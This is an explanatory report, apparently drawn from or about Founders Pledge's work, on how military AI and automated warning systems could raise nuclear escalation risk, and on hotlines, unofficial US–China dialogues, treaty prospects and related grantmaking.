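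Two systems can also interact dangerously when each works as its designers intended. Suppose two countries both have patrol drones that move closer to any aircraft that approaches them. A chance encounter could then become a confrontation that nobody ordered. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, compared this danger in an interview with 80,000 Hours to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. He asked whether there could be a "flash war". The comparison is useful but imperfect, because an exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the trades, and a missile strike can't be undone.

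Connected warning systems can also make a false alarm look independently confirmed. Suppose three programs each give a false alarm 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. But if the second and third programs repeat the first one's output, all three will be wrong one time in a hundred. Either way, an officer would see three systems in agreement. Tao therefore recommends that armed forces train such systems differently from one another and keep them from feeding each other's results.

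### Competition and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Competition can make all of these problems worse because rivals in a hurry spend less time on testing. Both the United States and China are adopting military AI quickly. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert 2026) describes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI. The planned uses of AI ranged from designing campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hiebert also cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes for piloting combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets. Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term because AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. In Rodriguez's summary of his view, the two countries are competing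 over whose armed forces can adopt the technology successfully.

In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hiebert writes that Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until they were reliable enough not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. According to headlines collected on EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page, by 24 February Hegseth had given the company until Friday the 27th to back down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a statement on the 26th, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on the 27th.

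The designation barred Anthropic from doing business with military contractors and gave the Pentagon six months to remove Anthropic's models. Yet the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that hours later, American forces relied on Claude for operations in Iran, including intelligence assessments and strike planning. OpenAI agreed to a replacement deal the day of the ban.

Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". The dispute shows how a government in a hurry can punish a supplier for caution. It is weaker evidence that companies abandon their limits, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into weapons. That restriction is probably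 not as strong as Anthropic's, because a model in the cloud can still help to choose targets.

### A false alarm, step by step

In an invented crisis between the United States and China, all four problems might combine like this:

1. The two navies have rushed new drones into service near Taiwan. Two of them exchange fire before any officer gives an order.
2. China moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. An American early-warning program classifies the movement as preparation for an attack.
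3. A decision-support program takes that warning as its input and recommends a higher state of alert. The officers on duty have only a few minutes, and the software has been right in every exercise.
4. The United States puts its nuclear forces on alert. Chinese leaders don't know about the false alarm, so they see an unprovoked threat and disperse more launchers.
5. The new movements push the American program's estimate higher. What began as a mistake now has real evidence behind it, and a president may consider striking first.

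Even a very accurate program could cause this. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of the crisis is 1 in 10,000, and that the program detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. In a million such days, it would give 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being true. But the program's operators would have seen it give the right answer on 99.9% of days, and would probably trust it.

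After the first exchange of fire, people approve every step. This is why Ruhl thought that a "human in the loop", someone who must approve what a machine recommends, was less of a solution than many people hoped. The person may have too little time to check the recommendation and too much confidence in it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also links this overconfidence, known as automation bias, to accidents and unintended conflict. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that long reliance on computers may also leave officials with less expertise of their own.

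Human approval still has some value. More than two-thirds of the people in Tao's experiment refused the recommendation even when the AI had a perfect record, whereas a system that acted on its own advice would have struck every time. People who had seen the AI fail did about as well as those with no AI, so training with deliberate failures might strengthen the safeguard. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that Congress should require minimum human involvement in decisions to kill. ARI acknowledges that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or decisions have to be fast, and that automation bias is worst in those same conditions.

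### A ban or smaller agreements

Ruhl advised donors to fund both research on strategic risks and work on confidence-building measures. These measures are limited steps, such as notification or an agreed rule of conduct, that make misunderstandings between rivals less likely without a full treaty. He wanted donors to focus on the states most likely to develop and use autonomous weapons, possibly starting with talks between two governments, rather than on including every country. He thought a binding ban would be harder to achieve, partly because the line between automated and autonomous weapons is blurry.

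Horowitz makes a similar argument in his 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He reasons that Washington and Beijing might agree on human involvement in early warning even while they compete, because both want to avoid an accidental war. He cites the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons, but cautions that such measures are "not a panacea".

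Many supporters of legal limits believe that a machine should never have the authority to decide to kill a person, whatever the effect on nuclear stability. On 25 August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed an appeal, first made three years earlier, for states to adopt bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, though they did not call for a blanket ban (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines.

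Some campaigners have also considered strategic risks. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre (2020) observed that very effective missile defences could upset the nuclear balance. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a ban on lethal weapons that target people, but he knew of nobody who wanted to ban automated defences on ships.

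Such a ban could protect civilians and soldiers from weapons that Ruhl's measures might never affect. But it would not cover early-warning and decision-support software, which matters most in a nuclear crisis. Donors who mainly want to prevent a great-power war therefore have good reason to follow Ruhl's advice, even if they agree with the moral case for a ban.

Events have supported Ruhl on the prospects for a treaty. The UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The talks are held under a convention that has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any member can stop a deal. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance that the United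 States signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 at 5%.

The same governments have also declined to sign some voluntary rules. Hiebert writes that more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participants signed the declaration, and the United States, China and Russia did not. Ruhl told donors not to prioritize broad summits like these, so the result in Spain is only weak evidence against bilateral talks. It does suggest that making rules voluntary isn't enough to get the major powers to agree to them.

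States could also agree on ways to interrupt a clash between machines. According to Rodriguez, Scharre thinks a total ban is unlikely but considers "circuit breakers" vital. On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall too fast. A military version would be harder to arrange because each side would have to trust the other to stop.

### The report after four years

In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), Matt Lerner compared the report with what had happened since. He found that one forecast had failed. Ruhl had cited a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, and it resolved "no" in January of that year. Lerner considered it a close call because, he wrote, slaughterbots were now regularly used in the fighting in Ukraine.

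Other accounts are more cautious. Keaten reported that, as of August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons in battle. By November, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts, but not widely. But Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes daily casualties from such weapons in Ukraine. The accounts may differ partly because people disagree about how much a drone must do on its own to count as autonomous, the problem Ruhl tried to avoid.

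The report had also included an estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing someone in war below $400. Lerner wrote that Ukraine was "almost there", at around $1,000 per Russian soldier. That is still two and a half times the estimate. A low cost also doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible, since a human pilot can fly a cheap drone too.

Lerner dated the creation of a US "Autonomous Warfare Command" to April 2026. He must have meant some earlier step, because Hegseth announced the Pentagon-wide command of that name only on 30 September, in a speech that Peniston (2026) covered in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The Pentagon hopes to launch it by October 2027 but first needs Congress's approval, according to Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Lerner was right about the direction of policy but described the command as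 more established than it was.

He also suggested that the report's prediction of dangerously fast decisions may already have come true in Iran. The news reports about Claude support the narrower claim that American forces used AI to plan strikes there. They don't show that commanders had too little time to think, or that AI made the war larger. Lerner also didn't describe any case in which AI pushed two nuclear powers towards war, which was Ruhl's central fear.

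The most alarming figure Lerner cited was a Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that slaughterbots would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Metaculus has also shown 80% for a nearly identical question. These forecasts cover terrorism and other violence outside war, so they are not evidence that military AI will start a war between great powers.

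## Hotlines and unofficial talks between rivals

A false alarm does less harm if the two governments can reach each other and believe what they hear. Ruhl recommended hotlines and Track II dialogues. Hotlines are direct links that leaders or commanders can use in a crisis. In Track II dialogues, retired officials and other experts from rival states hold unofficial talks, usually in calmer times. When serving officials also take part, organizers often call the talks Track 1.5. Ruhl rarely found that term useful, because Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and both sides usually brief their governments afterwards.

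### How a hotline works

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow travelled so slowly that Nikita Khrushchev once replied to John F. Kennedy over Radio Moscow. The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963. It carried typed messages, not voices, and it was fragile. In 1965 a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable. The two governments later moved the line to satellites and added fax and email.

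Ruhl studied hotlines for Founders Pledge and described three uses: calming a crisis, telling an enemy that an attack is limited, and arranging an end to a war. He borrowed the reasoning from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who can't talk must each guess where the other will stop, so they tend to settle on an obvious line, such as a border. If both have already crossed every obvious line, only an explicit message can propose a new one.

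The evidence that hotlines work is thin. No government has published a full list of when it used one. Ruhl classified the Washington–Moscow messages from the Six-Day War of 1967, all of which are now public, and counted 85.7% as crisis management, 4.8% as threats and 9.5% as mixed or unclear, which is consistent with 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21. These categories describe what the senders were trying to do, and the war might have stayed regional without the messages. In December 1984 Moscow reportedly used the line to warn that a stray missile was heading for Hamburg, though the missile crashed in Finland. But when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline.

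### Why Beijing may not answer

The United States and China set up a presidential line in 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Calls on the military line are arranged in advance. One side requests a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023). In a 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Ruhl wrote that "hotline" may be the wrong word for some of these systems.

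China has also ignored or refused calls during crises. Pacific Forum (2022) reports that Beijing answered no calls for 24 hours after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. The two militaries regularly use the 2008 line for routine business, but apparently did not use it when China seized an American underwater drone in 2016. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Chinese defence ministry refused a call because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school.

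Procedure is part of the explanation. Geographical reports that Chinese commanders are unlikely to speak to their American counterparts in an emergency without explicit instructions from the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Even a general who wanted to answer might have to wait for their approval.

China also has strategic reasons for not answering hotline calls. Fortune reports that its leaders suspect Americans want a hotline so that they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that Chinese defence scholars worry that a reliable way to calm a crisis would encourage an adversary to take more risks. If American ships sail closer to China's coast because a call can always defuse an incident, China can discourage them by refusing to answer.

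The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better equipment and standing permission to answer would help with slow procedure but not with deliberate refusal. Beijing sees some benefits in hotlines, including the chance to signal its intentions and to look like a responsible power, so American negotiators have something to offer. China has also often preferred intermediaries, as it did in the early 1970s before it had direct contact with Washington, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Improving Nuclear Hotlines* (2024).

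### Would the line survive a nuclear strike?

Hotlines might be most valuable after a war begins, when ordinary phones and the internet may have failed. But Ruhl found that existing lines may fail then too. Their terminals are in or near capitals, which are likely targets, and they depend on satellites, software and human operators. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could also disable their electronics. The technical details are secret, however, and one of Ruhl's main sources on the subject, the Australian scholar Desmond Ball, wrote in 1991.

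In a rough estimate of the value of a sturdier hotline, Ruhl assumed a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would escalate from a million deaths to a billion. If the hotline prevented one in a thousand of these escalations, it would cut the chance of escalation from 20% to 19.98%. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million, or about 2,000 lives a year.

By the same arithmetic, if leaders took slightly more risks because they trusted the line, and one extra war in 5,000 escalated, 2,000 more people would die each year. Ruhl admitted he did not know whether hotlines reduce or increase escalation. He also thought doubt about whether the line would survive might make leaders more cautious.

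Ruhl gave new hotlines a low priority because the most dangerous pairs of countries already have them. He would first pay for talks to find out why China doesn't answer hotline calls. He also wanted experiments that randomly assign teams in a simulated nuclear crisis to a working hotline or a broken one. He would fund sturdier technology later, perhaps CATALINK, the Institute for Security and Technology's crisis-communication project. Governments would have to adopt any new system, and Ruhl counted only three publicly known upgrades to the Washington-Moscow hotline in 59 years, or about a 5% chance of an upgrade in any one year.

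A reader of Ruhl's report pointed out that a hotline is least useful when two governments are publicly refusing to speak, because answering it would undermine that refusal. People below the leadership who already know each other can still explain what their leaders mean at such times.

### How unofficial talks reach officials

In Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Ruhl examined unofficial talks between rivals. He complained that supporters of such talks speak vaguely of "building trust" without explaining how the talks change what a government does.

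To illustrate the path he traced, suppose a retired Chinese general says over dinner that a new missile brigade is a response to American missile defences. Afterwards, the organizers ask the American participants what they heard and whether they believed it. One participant tells former colleagues at the Pentagon about the remark. Intelligence analysts compare it with satellite images and reports from other dialogues. If the evidence supports it, they may revise their assessment of China's intentions, and planners may eventually decide they need fewer weapons. Participants also notice who defers to whom and which proposals make the other side wince.

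The American and Chinese governments both expect participants in unofficial talks to report back. A former American official in one dialogue told the news site DefenseScoop that participants can "basically debrief over a beer". The official didn't mind Chinese intelligence officers taking notes, since their reports would deliver the message faster.

The clearest recent example comes from 2020, when parts of the Chinese armed forces apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials signalled their alarm through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The warning reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the Defense Telephone Link to tell their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming. Only one unnamed source describes how the warning travelled. If that account is accurate, the unofficial talks gave Washington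 a reason to call, and Beijing answered because it wanted the reassurance.

Ruhl listed seven ways in which unofficial talks can influence policy:

- They exchange information and may build trust.
- They solve technical problems for overworked diplomats, which he called a "diplomatic subsidy".
- They train experts whom governments can later hire.
- They prepare or support official negotiations, for instance by testing an idea before a diplomat risks proposing it.
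- They preserve contacts and progress when a new government loses interest.
- They draw both governments' attention to neglected dangers.
- They provide a channel in a crisis.

Ruhl thought drawing attention to dangers was the strongest of these, because Western donors can rarely pay for policy advocacy inside China. A closed system might even help, since the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that Soviet reformers could defeat powerful opponents once they won over the general secretary. China's system is similarly centralized, though Ruhl considered the comparison a major uncertainty. Centralization can also hinder reformers, because a leader who dislikes an idea can end the discussion.

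### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Ruhl's example of mistrust is Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States renounced such weapons under Richard Nixon and joined the 1972 treaty banning them. Soviet leaders apparently suspected that this was a trick to disarm them while the Americans continued their own work in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected, saw defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of a hidden weapons programme. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

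This is a severe case of the security dilemma. Ruhl suggested that more contact between experts might have prevented it, but his evidence also gives reason for doubt. Alibek wrote that even if Soviet spies found no proof, "there could be no doubt that such work continued". People who reason that way may also dismiss a visiting scientist's assurances. Soviet and American scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of talks about nuclear weapons and other dangers, and Biopreparat grew anyway. Talks alone were probably not enough, and inspections or visits to laboratories might have done more.

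### Contact, deception and leaks

Many organizers justify dialogue with contact theory, the idea in social psychology that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against them. Ruhl chose not to rely on it. A 2006 review of many studies found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. Squaring that figure implies that differences in contact account for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. The theory grew out of research on racial prejudice in settings such as student dormitories, but governments may have real conflicts of interest that friendship doesn't remove. It is also unclear how a few participants' warmer feelings would spread to a whole country. Ruhl added that a useful meeting might reduce trust, if participants learned from it that the other side was lying.

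Deception in unofficial talks is dangerous because a delegation might exaggerate its country's weapons or AI, and the other side might speed up its own programme in response. At talks organized by the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Unlike the number of missile silos, such a promise can't be checked by satellite. Ruhl wanted organizers to warn participants about deception beforehand, question them afterwards, ask for evidence and compare claims across several dialogues.

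Participants may also give away too much. One interviewee told Ruhl that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. This matters especially for AI because some methods that make a system safer, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make it more useful. Experts who explain such methods to a rival may reduce the risk of an accident but also strengthen the rival. Ruhl advised organizers to put the most sensitive topics off limits, but it is hard to decide which topics to exclude when safety is the reason for meeting.

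Ruhl would choose a dialogue by its subject, its ability to attract influential people, and its plan for getting ideas to officials. He did not recommend talks with no connection to policymaking. He favoured repeated meetings over several years and American delegations that include conservatives, so that the work can continue after an election. Founders Pledge found that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Ruhl defended good hotels, business-class flights and subsidized drinks because frank conversation often happens at the bar. His evidence came mostly from organizers and participants, who benefit from this spending.

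### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The best-known success is Pugwash's influence on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. American scientists feared that such defences would make war more likely. Each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and in a crisis the side that struck first would face only weakened retaliation, which its own defences might stop.

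Rani Martin examined the case, relying mainly on Evangelista's history, and found strong evidence that the talks changed minds. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Martin found no evidence that the argument originated at Pugwash, since the Americans arrived with it. The evidence that Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders was weak, partly because few records of private advice survive.

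Martin thought it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already given up on missile defence and would have signed anyway to get an agreement, or that some of their advisers still believed in the technology and the scientists' warnings were crucial. By that estimate, there is only about an even chance that one of the most celebrated unofficial dialogues was necessary for the Soviet decision. Martin also thought the treaty had little direct effect on the arms race, though it improved relations and made later agreements easier.

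Martin chose Pugwash because it looked like a big success, so the case doesn't show how often dialogues work. That would matter less if a few great successes produce most of the benefit, as Martin suspected. But the Soviet scientists also had unusually good access to their leaders, which few dialogues can expect. Clare supervised the study and Ruhl gave feedback on it, so it wasn't fully independent of the argument it supports.

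Ruhl also cited Tobias Böhmelt's statistical study of conflict mediation, which found that combining official and unofficial efforts was about 1.2 times as effective as official efforts alone. He considered it weak evidence because mediators may choose easier disputes and governments that want peace may welcome more kinds of talks.

### The Biden–Xi statement

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge says it funded dialogues that preceded the statement. In December 2024, the annual US defence law made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

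The order of events fits the theory but doesn't establish a cause. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear review, so only China's agreement needs explaining. Official diplomacy is an obvious alternative explanation. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months before the statement. Around the same time, American officials said that China had given no substantive response to three other proposals for reducing strategic risks. China may simply have accepted the proposal that required the smallest concession.

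A record of a Chinese participant taking the idea or its wording from a dialogue to the officials who prepared the summit would be better evidence. The dialogues may still have made an agreement easier to reach, even if they were not the reason for it. For example, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had spent years working out shared definitions of terms such as "autonomy" in their talks on AI, and Founders Pledge had supported that dialogue with $100,000.

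### What the fund paid for

Founders Pledge makes some grants from its GCR Fund and advises outside donors on others, which the donors make themselves. Its public descriptions of grants don't always distinguish the two. In *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, Founders Pledge says it "stepped in" with $200,000 for the Pacific Forum's nuclear talks, but its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page lists the same grant as advised. The much larger grant for the Carnegie Endowment's "Averting Armageddon" project was also advised, and only part of that project consists of dialogues.

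| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Forum, US–China–Russia nuclear talks (2025) | $250,000 | GCR Fund |
| Center for a New American Security, AI talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (2025) | $250,000 | GCR Fund |
| INHR, US–China talks on AI and biosecurity (2025) | $200,000 | GCR Fund |
| Institute for Security and Technology, planning for US–China AI talks (2025) | $140,000 | GCR Fund |
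| Brookings and Hoover Institutions, briefings based on US–China AI talks (2025) | $50,000 | GCR Fund |
| Inter Mediate, talks among nuclear experts (2025) | $40,000 | GCR Fund, as its share of a joint grant |
| Carnegie Endowment, AI policy work and dialogues (agreed from December 2024) | $300,000 | GCR Fund and other donors |
| Pacific Forum, US–China nuclear talks (2023) | $200,000 | Outside donors, on advice |
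| Carnegie Endowment, "Averting Armageddon" (2024) | $2.5 million | Outside donors, on advice |

The six grants from 2025 total $930,000, a little over half of what the fund gave that year. More than a quarter of that sum went to talks between the United States and friendly governments in Asia. Those governments matter because their companies make advanced chips and the machines used to make them, but the talks do little to reduce misunderstanding with China. The 2023 Pacific Forum grant is easier to connect to a result, since Founders Pledge reports that it let the group restart the only unofficial US–China dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear issues and meet in person for the first time in five years.

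In 2024 Ruhl's team also helped design the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, with a $429,000 grant. Officials had complained that nobody could see the whole field of unofficial talks, so some subjects got several dialogues and others none. The US National Academy of Sciences set up the Conclave as a twice-yearly meeting for policymakers and dialogue organizers. Organizers who compare notes there may also spot a false story that several delegations are telling. Founders Pledge says the Conclave has since attracted more funders, which suggests interest but doesn't show that policy has improved.

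The fund received $8.25 million in 2025 and granted $1.68 million. In early December it still had $7.46 million, and Founders Pledge said it would spend most of that in the coming quarters after strong fundraising late in the year. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give a total of only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. The balance could therefore have paid for the whole field for nearly two years, and perhaps more than seven. At that point, the fund was probably limited less by money than by the difficulty of finding good organizers and getting influential people to attend.

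So far in 2026, much of the new money has gone to work other than talks between rival powers. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, worth about $1.16 million, for testing advanced AI and coordinating its governance, and none for such talks. Of that total, $200,000 came from Founders Pledge's community of donors rather than the fund. In October the fund gave $100,000 to continue dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, and $80,000 for US–China discussions and a US–Russia exercise on how a conflict in space could turn nuclear. It also gave $70,000 for a study of an independent centre that would track objects in orbit, making governments less likely to mistake an accident for an attack on the satellites that control nuclear forces.
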